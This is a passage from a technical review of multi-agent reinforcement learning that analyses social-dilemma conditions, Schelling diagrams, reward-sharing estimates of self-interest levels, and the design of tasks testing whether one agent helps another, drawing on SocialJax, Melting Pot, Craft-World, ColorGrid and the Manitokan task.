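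R_c(0) is the average return of the cooperators in a group that has none, so it is undefined, and nobody can check the second condition as printed. The diagrams in the same paper avoid the problem because they plot R_d(l) against R_c(l + 1). These are the two returns open to one agent when l of the others cooperate: if it defects, the group has l cooperators, and if it cooperates, the group has l + 1. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues give these quantities their own names, D(x) = R_d(x) and C(x) = R_c(x + 1), where x is the number of other agents that cooperate. The conditions then become:

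- C(N − 1) > D(0): an agent earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): a cooperator earns more among cooperators than among defectors.
- D(x) > C(x) when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

The printed version can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that cleaning gives each of the five agents, including the cleaner, a reward of 5, but reduces the cleaner's own reward by 4. An agent gains 1 by cleaning whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma. But defectors earn 4 more than cooperators in any mixed group, so comparing R_d(i) with R_c(i) would indicate greed. The error comes from comparing two agents in the same group instead of comparing what one agent would earn under each of its two choices.

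Averages are also misleading when agents differ. If one agent in five would gain 10 by defecting and each of the other four would lose 1 by defecting, the average gain from defecting is 1.2, although four of the five have no reason to defect. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore states the conditions and plots the curves separately for each agent.

### A worked example with five agents

Suppose five agents live beside a river. Each agent that cleans the river raises every agent's reward by 2, including its own, but also reduces its own reward by 4. If x others clean, a defector gets 2x and a cooperator gets 2(x + 1) − 4, which is 2x − 2.

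| Other agents that clean (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector, D(x) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Cooperator, C(x) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Full cooperation earns each agent 6 and full defection earns each 0, so the first condition holds. The second also holds, because 6 is more than the −2 that a lone cleaner gets. At the left end of the table, where no other agent cleans, a defector earns 0 and a cooperator −2, so there is fear. At the right end, where all the others clean, a defector earns 8 and a cooperator 6, so there is greed. Because both are present, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for five agents. Cleaning takes 4 from an agent's reward but returns 2 through cleaner water, so the agent loses 2 overall.

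A group would settle on a stable outcome, where no cleaner would gain by stopping and no defector would gain by starting to clean. In the table, defecting always earns 2 more, so the only stable outcome is that nobody cleans.

The payoff curves for cooperating and defecting can also cross. Suppose cleaning has no effect until three agents do it. If at most one other agent cleans, a cooperator loses 4 and a defector earns 0. If two others clean, the agent's own effort starts the apples growing, so it earns 2 by cleaning and 0 by defecting. If three or four others clean, defecting is better again, by 2. This game has two stable outcomes, one in which nobody cleans and one in which exactly three agents do. Cleaning is the third cleaner's best choice, so an experimenter would be wrong to count its work as a sacrifice.

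### When the group does best with some defectors

The conditions of Hughes and colleagues compare full cooperation with full defection but do not cover what the group earns in between. A world can meet them even if the group does best when some agents defect. Perolat and colleagues found a related case in their apple field with twelve agents, using a diagram that compared agents that used the time-out beam with agents that did not. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for all twelve to use it. The average return was highest when five agents used the beam and seven did not, because removing agents relieved the pressure on the apples, so neither choice was simply the cooperative one.

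The incentives also changed during training, so a Schelling diagram describes them at only one stage of learning. After 500 episodes, each agent that stopped using the beam lowered everyone else's return. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents had stopped, each additional agent that stopped raised the returns of the remaining beam users and lowered the returns of the rest.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, set a stricter test, which requires the group's total reward to rise whenever one more agent cooperates, whatever the others do. They call a game that passes this test a strict dilemma if defecting always gives the individual a higher reward, and a partial one if it does so only for some choices by the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma is strict, and Chicken and Stag Hunt are partial. The simple river example is also strict,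 because each cleaner adds 10 to the group's benefits and gives up 4. The version that needs three cleaners fails the test, because the first two each lower the total by 4.

That seems too severe, since a river that one agent cannot clean alone is a natural kind of public good. But the test does identify worlds in which "cooperation" harms the group, and a designer can guard against them by plotting the group's total next to the two curves.

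### Where the cooperators and defectors come from

Hughes and colleagues altered each world to force the behaviour they wanted. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from taking apples where few were left, which made those agents cooperate. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and encouraged the others to clean by giving them a small reward based on the group's results. Both worlds then met the conditions for the intended dilemma.

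This method leaves little doubt about what each agent is doing, but an agent that cannot clean differs slightly from one that chooses not to. A selfish agent might clean a little when the apples run out and earn more than the disabled one. The diagram would then understate the reward for defecting.

In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues kept the world the same and changed the reward, training cooperators in groups with a common reward and defectors in groups with individual rewards. They then ran mixed groups of cooperators and defectors for 30 episodes and averaged the returns. The method works in any world because the designer does not need to know in advance what cooperation looks like.

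One weakness of this method is that the labels "cooperator" and "defector" describe how an agent was rewarded, not what it does. Each policy was also trained only alongside policies with the same label. A cooperator may therefore do badly among defectors because cooperating puts it at a disadvantage, or because it never trained in a field that others strip bare. In Cleanup, the defectors come from groups whose mean return was 0, so they can have had little practice at eating apples. If they still earn more than the cleaners, a skilled free rider would probably earn even more.

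OpenSocialJax obtains policies without training. Guo and colleagues gave the language model GPT-6-Luna one of two roles in otherwise identical instructions. The cooperator is told to be willing to act for everyone if this lets the others eat more. The defector is told to pursue only its own interest, but it is not forbidden to clean and can do so if it judges that cleaning would benefit it. No agent knows the others' roles. Both of the suite's worlds met the conditions, though the result depends on how well the model plays and how it interprets its role.

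### How the verdict depends on the policies

Guo and colleagues matched each SocialJax world to a classic dilemma based on its design and also drew its Schelling diagram, so readers can compare the two.

| World | Dilemma suggested by the design | Motive for defecting in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Prisoner's Dilemma (greed and fear) | Fear |
| Harvest, all three maps | Tragedy of the commons | Fear |
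| Gift Refinement | Stag Hunt (fear) | Fear |
| Mushrooms | Chicken (greed) | Fear |
| Coop Mining | Stag Hunt (fear) | Mainly greed |
| Cleanup | Tragedy of the commons | Greed |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Prisoner's Dilemma (greed and fear) | Mainly greed |

Coins, Mushrooms and Coop Mining did not behave as labelled. In Coop Mining, cooperators mine mostly gold, which leaves more iron for a defector.

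The diagram for Coins shows fear but no greed, which would mean that an agent with a cooperating partner earns more by cooperating. The rules seem to contradict this. A selfish agent could follow a cooperator's route exactly and also pick up any coin of the partner's colour along the way. Each of those coins would add 1 to its return, and only the partner would bear the loss. The defecting policies that Guo and colleagues trained were apparently not good enough to profit from this. A designer who relied on the diagram alone would conclude that Coins tests only trust, when it also tests whether an agent can resist an easy gain.

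In Cleanup, at least three agents have to clean before any apples grow. The diagram shows greed but no fear, because an agent that cleans gives up only the apples it could have eaten in the meantime, and no apples grow when fewer than three agents clean. The river example had fear because it penalized cleaning even when the cleaning achieved nothing.

In Harvest, a single defector on the open map severely reduces the others' returns, because it eats the last apple in one patch after another. On the map with two closed rooms, it takes more than one defector to do severe damage, because a lone defector that has emptied one room has to find the entrance to the other. When there are many cooperators, a lone defector also destroys patches it could have eaten from later, which may be why cooperating earned more when everyone else cooperated.

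Another experiment on Harvest gave a different result. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained seven agents in Melting Pot's version and ran each mixture of cooperators and defectors for 225 episodes. Defecting always earned more, however many others cooperated. Their agents had first learned to harvest alone, so their defectors may have been better at defecting. The rules support the result, since an agent could copy the cooperators until the last few steps and then eat everything within reach.

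Policies labelled "cooperator" and "defector" can also differ much less than the labels suggest. In Cleanup, Willis and colleagues' cooperators and defectors both cleaned the river, and the main difference was that cooperators started at a lower level of pollution. In both worlds, each set of policies came from a single training run, so running 225 episodes reduces the noise within that run but not the variation between runs.

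### When a poor result is not a dilemma

The same study tested Externality Mushrooms, the Melting Pot world on which SocialJax's Mushrooms is based. Agents trained from scratch on individual rewards ate almost only red mushrooms, which benefit the eater alone, and earned low returns, which looks like a social dilemma. Willis and colleagues then trained agents that started alone and gained partners one at a time, still using individual rewards. These agents ate more of the green mushrooms, whose reward everyone shares, and the groups earned more.

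In this version, eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms therefore grows more food for its neighbours, and it shares in the reward when they eat it. Eating green was the better choice even for a selfish agent, but the benefit arrived so many steps later that agents trained from scratch did not discover it. The world did not contain the intended dilemma, because the Schelling diagram showed that cooperating generally earned more than defecting and that the group's total was highest with one defector.

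A gap between returns under individual and common rewards therefore does not prove that a dilemma exists. SocialJax bases its finding of fear in its own Mushrooms world on defectors trained from scratch, so that finding deserves some caution, although the regrowth rules differ. Training agents in smaller groups first, as Willis and colleagues did, is a good way to distinguish selfishness from a failure to learn.

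### Measuring the size of the dilemma

A Schelling diagram shows whether a conflict exists. To measure how large it is, Willis and colleagues ask how much of each other's reward agents would have to share before cooperating became the best choice for each of them. Under this scheme, called reward exchange, every agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i receives

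r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

At s = 1, agents keep all of their own reward. At s = 1/n, each agent receives an equal part of the total, so the reward is common. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share agents can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. The lower s* is, the more agents must share to make cooperation the best choice, and the more severe the conflict.

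For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the calculation has two cases:

- The partner cooperates. Cooperating gives 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3, and defecting gives 4s + 0(1 − s) = 4s. Cooperating is better if s is below 0.75.
- The partner defects. Cooperating gives 0s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 4s, and defecting gives 1s + 1(1 − s) = 1. Cooperating is again better if s is below 0.75.

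At exactly 0.75 the agent is indifferent, so the self-interest level is 0.75. For Chicken and Stag Hunt it is 2/3.

When the effects of cooperating do not depend on what others do, the level is b/(b + c), where c is what an agent loses by cooperating and b is the average gain to each of the others. After the exchange, the agent loses sc and gains (1 − s)b, so it benefits from cooperating if s is below this level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, c is 1 and b is 3, which gives 0.75. In the river example, c and b are both 2, which gives 0.5. Doubling every payoff, for example by doubling the number of apples at stake, does not change the level because it depends only on the ratio of b to c.

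The number of agents affects the level only if it changes b or c. In the river example, each cleaner gives 2 to everyone, so the level stays at 0.5 regardless of group size. If a cleaner instead produced a fixed total of 10 to be divided equally, the level would fall from 0.5 with five agents to 0.25 with ten.

Sharing equally with everyone can also make players give away more of their rewards than necessary. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives 3 to one neighbour. With equal sharing, players can keep up to 60% of their rewards before defecting becomes the better choice. If each player shares only with the one whose choice affects it, they can keep up to 75%. In a grid world where agents mostly affect those nearby, equal sharing may therefore make the conflict look worse than it is.

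### Estimates for grid worlds

Nobody can calculate s* exactly for a grid world, because there are too many policies to compare. Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated it by first training agents on individual rewards, adding one agent at a time, until selfish habits had formed in the full group. They then lowered s in stages and trained for another 9,000 episodes at each stage, with five separate runs. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total return was not statistically worse than the best they found.

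The test is demanding because it starts from selfish agents. If even these agents end up cooperating, cooperation is unlikely to be just one of several stable outcomes.

In Harvest, groups of two to four agents did well without sharing rewards, but groups of five to seven stripped the field of apples. With seven agents, the mean total return rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, so the estimate lies between these values of s. At s = 0.29, an apple that an agent collects adds 2.5 times as much to its reward as one that another agent collects.

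For Cleanup, the estimate is 0.25 to 0.29. If costs and benefits were constant, a level of 0.25 among seven agents would mean that an agent gives up one apple for every two that the other six gain in total. In a recorded run after training with exchange, one agent cleaned full-time and collected no apples, so its reward came from its share of the others' apples.

These figures are less precise than they look. In Cleanup, the result at s = 0.29 was worse than the best with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues counted a result as worse if its p-value was under 0.1, but the more usual threshold of 0.05 would move the estimate up to between 0.29 and 0.33. At an s slightly above the estimated range, agents also learned to cooperate when they started from policies learned alone, without selfish habits formed in a group, but they learned more slowly.

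Guo and colleagues ran a simpler version in SocialJax. They trained agents at several exchange ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means that an agent counts another agent's reward half as much as its own. They then looked for the smallest ratio that reached 95% of the best mean return. The last column converts that ratio into the share s that each agent keeps.

| World | Return at 0.25 | Return at 0.5 | Return at 0.75 | Common reward | Smallest ratio that suffices | Share kept |
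|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Harvest: Open | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 (common) | 0.14 |
| Harvest: Closed | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Cleanup | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Coop Mining | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Mushrooms | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
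| Gift Refinement | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 (common) | 0.20 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Coop Mining needs the least sharing. Gift Refinement needs full sharing, and its return falls by about a third at a ratio of 0.75, which suggests a strong temptation to keep tokens. For comparing worlds with different numbers of agents, the ratio is a better guide than the share kept, because under full sharing an agent keeps 0.5 in a group of two but only 0.14 in a group of seven.

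The result agrees with that of Willis and colleagues for Cleanup but not for Harvest. Agents on SocialJax's open map needed a fully common reward to cooperate, while Melting Pot's agents cooperated at s = 0.29. The two versions differ in their maps and in what agents see, but training is also a likely cause, because the SocialJax agents did not first learn to harvest alone. Guo and colleagues' ratios are best read as the amount of sharing that one learning method needed, since they are not presented as formal estimates of s*.

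### Credit assignment and lazy agents

In Cleanup, all three partial sharing ratios outperformed a common reward, by the widest margin at 0.5. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because the standard deviations were 340 at 0.5 and 90 under the common reward. Incentives alone should not produce this result, since a common reward removes the conflict completely. Guo and colleagues favour an explanation based on the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which action led to a reward.

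Under a common reward, an agent walking in circles is still rewarded when another agent eats an apple, so the learning algorithm may reinforce the circling. Hughes and colleagues note that such spurious rewards become a bigger problem as groups grow.

A rough calculation shows why partial sharing can help. Suppose the rewards of seven agents fluctuate independently and by the same amount. Compared with individual rewards, the effect of eating an apple is only 0.38 times as clear against these fluctuations under a common reward, and 0.63 times as clear at a sharing ratio of 0.5. Cleaning benefits everyone, so sharing makes its effect clearer, by a factor of 2.65 under a common reward and 2.53 at a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 0.5 therefore keeps nearly all of the improvement for cleaning and obscures the effect of eating much less than a common reward does. Real fluctuations are not independent,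 since all the agents depend on the same river, but the trade-off should be similar.

A common reward can also teach an agent to be lazy. If its partners are already skilled, its clumsy attempts to join in may lower the total reward, so it learns to stay out of the way. But doing nothing is sometimes the right policy. In Willis and colleagues' Harvest runs, seven agents with a fully common reward collected less than a single agent had collected alone, so all seven would have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner while one harvested.

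Both problems affect the test for a dilemma, because SocialJax takes its cooperators from groups trained on a common reward. Some of those policies may be lazy or poorly trained, so a group with three "cooperators" may contain fewer than three cleaners. Willis and colleagues took their cooperators for Harvest and Cleanup from agents trained at the estimated self-interest level. In both worlds, these agents performed better than those trained on a common reward. With either source, it helps to count how much waste each supposed cooperator removes, or how many last apples it leaves, before drawing the curves.

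## Building tasks in which one agent needs another's help

An agent that clears waste in Cleanup also grows apples for itself, so the same act serves the agent and the group. A one-sided helping task avoids this overlap by making one agent the helper and the other the recipient. It has four parts:

- The recipient has a need that it cannot meet alone.
- The helper is able to meet that need.
- The helper has some way of finding out what the need is.
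- The helper gets no reward from the world for helping.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

If the recipient can meet its need alone, its success or failure is weak evidence about the helper. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) puts four agents in a 30-by-30 grid where each quarter grows a different type of berry. An agent's reward at the end of an episode rises steeply with the number of types it has collected, and trees in the centre mark a place to leave berries for others. By the end of 7,000 episodes, the agents dropped almost no berries, which the paper describes as selfish. But an agent could also have collected all four types by walking to the other quarters, and most stayed in their own. Their poor results may come from too little exploration as much as from reluctance to share.

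If the helper cannot meet the other agent's need, researchers can't infer anything about its motives from its failure to help. They usually check for this by training the same helper on the recipient's reward. If it still fails, the task is too hard for the learning method.

A helper that cannot find out what the recipient needs will look the same as one that ignores the need.

Finally, a helper that is rewarded for helping may just be pursuing its own reward. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024), for example, describes a world in which an agent scores each time it lets the other eat from the only food tile. In Dictate apples, by contrast, the helper can lose apples by pressing the button but cannot gain any.

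If helping earns no reward, a reinforcement learner has nothing to learn from. In the door task, a helper that receives only environment reward gets zero whether it stands on the switch or wanders about. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward or let both agents share in the recipient's success. If the helper then helps, this reward was sufficient, and comparison with an otherwise identical helper trained without it shows whether it was necessary.

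### Opening a door to widen another agent's choices

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an agent that could help another agent without knowing its goal. They rewarded the helper for increasing the number of places the other agent could reach, since an agent with more options can usually pursue its goal better, whatever that goal is.

In two small grid environments, a helper can affect whether a leader reaches an apple. Each cell holds at most one agent at a time. In the Door grid, the leader can reach the apple only if the helper stands on a distant switch to open the door. In the Dead End grid, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a short corridor. The leader can reach it alone unless the helper stands in the entrance, so this grid only tests whether the helper keeps out of the way.

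The researchers define the leader's choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each state is. It equals −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the leader is in state s after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropic choice for the next step only. If every action leads to a different state, it depends only on how evenly the leader's policy spreads its probability over the actions.

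The helper learns to maximise C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …, where Cₜ is the leader's choice at step t and γ is the helper's discount factor. Suppose the leader is equally likely to be in either of two cells when a door is closed, and in any of eight when it is open. Opening the door then raises entropic choice from 1 to 3 (using base-2 logarithms), so the helper has a reason to open it even though it knows nothing about the apple.

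The state of the world includes the helper's own position, so the helper could raise the count just by moving around. To prevent this, the calculation treats the helper as standing still for the next n steps.

The leader first spent 300,000 steps learning to reach the apple while the helper moved at random. The researchers then fixed the leader's policy and trained the helper with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They tried look-aheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. On such a small grid, looking 12 steps ahead is equivalent to unlimited look-ahead.

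The helper opened the door in the Door grid and kept clear of the corridor in the Dead End grid when it had a long look-ahead and the higher discount factor. With a short look-ahead and the lower discount factor, it did not learn to open the door. The discount factor matters because the helper has to walk to the switch before the leader's options improve. An improvement five steps away counts 0.17 times as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.7, but 0.00001 times as much at γ = 0.1.

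With a short look-ahead and the higher discount factor, the helper blocked the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader from the apple, because an agent in a dead end has few possible next moves. Testing only on the Door grid would not have revealed this failure.

For comparison, a helper that was rewarded whenever the leader got the apple succeeded every time, so both tasks were learnable. The researchers also tested Assistance via Empowerment, an earlier method that rewards a helper for increasing another agent's control over its surroundings. This method needs access to a simulator. The helper using it opened the door with look-aheads of 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor clear with look-aheads of 1 and 2 steps, so only a look-ahead of 2 worked in both grids.

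Another weakness of entropy as a measure of choice is that it is also low when an agent knows exactly where it wants to go. A leader that picks one of five actions 96% of the time has an immediate choice of 0.32, while one that picks among all five at random has 2.32. A helper could therefore gain by keeping the leader undecided.

In a version of level-based foraging, both agents had to stand beside an apple to collect it. Replacing a randomly acting partner with a cooperative one raised the leader's average immediate choice from 19% to 55% of its maximum, and its reward from 4% to 94%. A helper trained to increase the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. However, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, whereas a helper in a real application would have to estimate it by watching the leader.

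In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three pursuers. Helpers trained on the leader's choice protected it better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, while the large penalty in its reward comes only when a pursuer catches it. A helper trained on exactly the right reward can therefore still fail if that reward comes too rarely to learn from.

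### Leaving a key within reach

The helper in the door task has no job of its own. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the helper one. Its grid, Craft-World, contains a toolshed, materials and a factory where agents make boxes. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. An agent that has finished its box can return the key to one of two marked places or leave with it, in which case the next agent can't make a box.

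In the main experiment, the helper works alone and the recipient enters after it has left. Each step costs an agent 1. The helper can also carry extra wood to the factory for the recipient, at an additional cost of 12. Its reward is

- α₁r₁ on every step, where r₁ is its own environment reward;
- plus γα₂ Σ P(V)V(s′) on the last step.

Here s′ is the state the helper leaves the world in, and V(s′) is the return another agent can expect from that state. P(V) is the probability that V correctly describes the other agent, since the helper may be unsure who comes next or what they want. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much weight the helper gives to the other agent's return.

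The recipient learned its policy first. The researchers then trained the helper with Q-learning at 700 values of α₂ between 0 and 7, for 700,000 steps each. At α₂ = 0, the helper left with the key, and at small positive values, it put the key back. At higher values, it also carried extra materials to the factory and left the key near the door where the recipient would enter.

A second experiment put both agents in the world at once and removed the option of carrying extra materials. The recipient followed a fixed set of rules, and whenever it earned a reward, the helper received α₂ times that amount. The last column shows how far helping lowered the helper's return below its best of −24.

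| α₂ | What the helper does | Helper's return | Recipient's return | Total | Helping cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 | 0 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 | 1 |
| Above 1 | Lets the recipient use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 | 9 |

Putting the key back lowers the helper's return by 1 and raises the recipient's by 90, so it is worthwhile for the helper when 90α₂ is greater than 1, or when α₂ exceeds 1/90 (about 0.011). Letting the recipient go first lowers the helper's return by another 8 and raises the recipient's by 8, so it is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1. An experimenter who looked only at the recipient's return would rate the most self-sacrificing helper highest, although letting the recipient go first adds nothing to the two agents' total return.

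Helping one agent can harm another. In one example, an agent's shortest route to the exit crosses a neighbour's garden, which reduces the neighbour's reward by 20. If the agent gives no weight to the neighbour's reward, it walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 of its own reward to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too.

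Under the first experiment's reward formula, the helper receives its share of the recipient's expected return only when it finishes, so if that return is negative, the helper may do better by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and finishing is possible from every state. Craft-World meets these conditions, but a world with positive rewards along the way might not.

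### Helping with a goal that is hidden and changes

The Craft-World helper receives an estimate of what the recipient would gain, so it does not have to work out what the recipient needs. *ColorGrid* (2025) makes working this out the main difficulty. A leader and a follower move around a 32-by-32 grid in which blocks of three colours fill 10% of the cells. At any time, collecting one colour earns a reward and collecting either of the others incurs a penalty of 1. The rewarded colour changes with a probability of about 2% per step, or once every 48 steps on average. The leader always knows the rewarded colour, while the follower has to infer it from the leader's movements.

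This task lacks two features of a one-sided helping task, since the leader can collect blocks without the follower and both agents receive the same reward for every block either of them collects. A follower that does nothing therefore gives up its own reward too, so its inaction is not evidence of selfishness.

The researchers trained followers alongside a skilled leader whose policy was fixed, and varied the reward for the right colour. The followers learned independently with PPO, which improves a policy in small steps.

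| Reward for the right colour | Average value of a random block | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | To collect every colour |
| 2 | 0 | To collect mostly the right colour, with mistakes |
| 1 | −0.33 | To collect nothing |

In the first case, the follower would look helpful to an experimenter who counted only the right-coloured blocks. The number of wrong-coloured blocks shows that it had not learned what the leader wanted.

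For comparison, the researchers wrote a follower that goes to the nearest block of whatever colour the leader last collected. This simple rule clearly outperformed all three trained followers, so the leader's behaviour contained enough information for a follower to help, and the trained followers had not learned to use it. The finding is tentative because each trained follower's result comes from a single run.

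In another set of experiments, averaged over three runs, both agents were told the right colour. A block of the right colour earned a reward of 1, so choosing a block at random still lost reward on average. In some runs, the penalty for wrong blocks started at zero and rose to its full size between steps 4 million and 10 million of 80 million. In some runs, the agents also had to predict the right colour as a training task.

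| Penalty for wrong blocks | Prediction task | Combined reward over 128 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full from the start | No | −1.0 |
| Full from the start | Yes | −0.7 |
| Rises gradually | No | 32.8 |
| Rises gradually | Yes | 48.8 |

When the full penalty applied from the start, the agents avoided all blocks, even though they knew which colour to collect. They had stopped exploring before they learned to collect selectively.

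Raising the penalty for mistakes gradually was not enough when the follower did not know the right colour. The follower explored while there was no penalty, then stopped collecting blocks as the penalty rose. Followers that had first trained with full information did better. Keeping the right colour constant made little difference to the reward, which suggests that changes in the colour were not the main obstacle.

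### Help that the recipient cannot see

In ColorGrid, the helper lacks information about the recipient. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies a case where the recipient cannot see the act that helped it. Its environment, the Manitokan task, is named after the practice, among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, of leaving goods at effigies for strangers to use.

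The world is a 4-by-4 grid with two agents, a door for each of them and one key. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it. An agent earns a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent receives another 1 when both doors are open. The agent that opens its door first therefore has to drop the key so that the other can use it. The other agent cannot tell whether a key it finds on the floor was left there or had been there from the start.

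The helper gives up almost nothing by dropping the key and can triple its return from 0.5 to 1.5, so a purely selfish agent should learn to do it. But the helper gets the extra reward only if the other agent finds the key, carries it to its door and opens it. This rarely happens early in training, so the helper gets little evidence that dropping the key leads to the reward.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, each in ten runs of 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel copies of the world. All nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Several stopped dropping the key altogether. A series of further tests narrowed down the cause:

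- One agent alone with one key and one door could learn to open it, so the basic actions were learnable.
- Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. The failure therefore had some other cause than uncertainty about their own progress.
- Telling agents which action they had just taken helped one method, a standard policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns. Its agents now opened both doors far more often than random ones, but results varied widely between runs. The other methods tested with this information still failed.
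- Giving policy-gradient agents their last eight actions worked about as well as giving them one, but shuffling the eight reduced success almost to zero. The agents needed to know the order of events.
- An additional reward for dropping the key after opening the door made these agents learn faster. A penalty for keeping it taught them to avoid the key altogether.

These tests point to a failure to connect an action with its delayed effect. The researchers also added a term to the learning rule, derived to account for how the joint reward depends on a policy that is still changing. In training runs of 26,000 episodes, agents with a version of this term that uses only their own policy succeeded more consistently than ordinary policy-gradient agents.

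Success also depended on a seemingly minor rule, the order of moves. It fell sharply when the agents alternated who moved first between episodes, and almost disappeared when the first mover was random. A designer should therefore report the order of moves and test more than one.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

An agent may fail to help because it does not know that help is needed, cannot learn the necessary actions, or gains nothing by helping. None of the four designs can separate all three causes.

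Craft-World gives the clearest test of whether an agent fails to help because it lacks an incentive. Only α₂ changes, while the helper's abilities and surroundings stay the same, so an agent that keeps the key at α₂ = 0 and returns it at α₂ = 0.02 lacked only a reason to help. However, the helper receives the recipient's expected return directly, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have recognised the need on its own. In ColorGrid, the experimenter can show or hide the goal, which helps distinguish an agent that doesn't know the goal from one that has difficulty learning. Its agents share a reward, so it cannot test whether one would sacrifice its own reward to help another. The Manitokan task is best for finding out why learning fails, but it also rewards the helper.

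A designer can combine their strengths by testing four helpers in one world, in the order shown in the table. Each row applies only if the helpers above it succeeded.

| Helper | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|
| Follows written rules and uses only what a learner could observe | The task is impossible, or the rules are poor |
| Learns from the recipient's reward and is told the need | It cannot learn the actions |
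| Learns from the recipient's reward and has to infer the need | It does not recognise the need |
| Learns only from its own environment reward | It gains nothing by helping |

Craft-World would suit this test if it were changed so that the next agent needed either a hammer or an axe. The experimenter could then tell the helper which one or let it find out by watching. If the second helper in the table fails, what happened in the game of tag suggests that the designer should also try a more frequent reward before concluding that the actions are too hard.

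The experimenter also has to record whether each helper had a chance to help. Some of Malenfant and Richards' agents never dropped the key because they had stopped picking it up, so the researchers also calculated how often agents dropped the key in episodes where they had held it.

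## Setting and varying the cost of helping

A one-sided helping task shows whether an agent helps at one particular cost. By varying the cost, researchers can also find out how much the agent will give up before it stops. The helping cost is the difference between two returns:

helping cost = the helper's best own return without helping − its own return when helping

The cost of helping is the return a helper could get by ignoring its partner minus the return it gets when it helps. Both returns count only environment reward and come from the same world with the same recipient. For example, if a helper could collect 40 apples in an episode by ignoring its partner, but helps six times and collects 31, its helping cost is 9 apples, or 1.5 per act of help.

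The first of these returns is harder to measure because a helper that helps never produces it. One way to estimate it is to train copies of the helper on environment reward alone, with the helping action disabled, and take the best copy's average return. If the copies are badly trained, the estimated cost of helping will be too low. For example, if the best copy collected 33 apples instead of 40, the cost would appear to be 2 instead of 9. The helper may also be a worse forager than the best copy, which would make the estimate too high. Measuring the helper's return in episodes where nobody needs help separates the effect of poor foraging from that of helping. If the helper collects 37 apples in those episodes, 3 of the 9 missing apples are due to poor foraging and 6 to helping.

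The cost of helping can also be negative. In the Manitokan task, an agent that drops the key raises its own return from 0.5 to 1.5 if its partner then opens the other door, so the cost of helping is −1.

### Three games with one button

Hughes and colleagues built three small games that differ mainly in the cost of helping. Two agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only through a button that one of them can press. An agent earns reward only by collecting apples, and the episode ends when none are left.

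| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | Apples the presser loses | Which agents pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give apples | Twice as many on the left | The left agent adds apples to the right room | None | Those with the guilt-like term |
| Dictate apples | All on the left | The left agent sends its uneaten apples to the right room | All that it sends | Those with the guilt-like term |
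| Take apples | Twice as many on the left | The right agent removes the uneaten apples from the left room | None | Those with a dislike of earning less than others |

Ordinary agents did not press the button in any of the three games, but agents with the guilt-like term pressed it in both Give apples and Dictate apples. In Take apples, agents that disliked earning less than others destroyed the richer agent's apples, even though they gained none themselves.

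Helping in Give apples is weak evidence of generosity on its own. Pressing takes at least one step, which delays the agent's next apple, but at a discount factor of 0.99 a one-step delay lowers the value of the remaining apples by only 1%. Even very slight concern for the other agent could outweigh that loss. Dictate apples tests whether the agent still helps when it has to give up some of its own reward.

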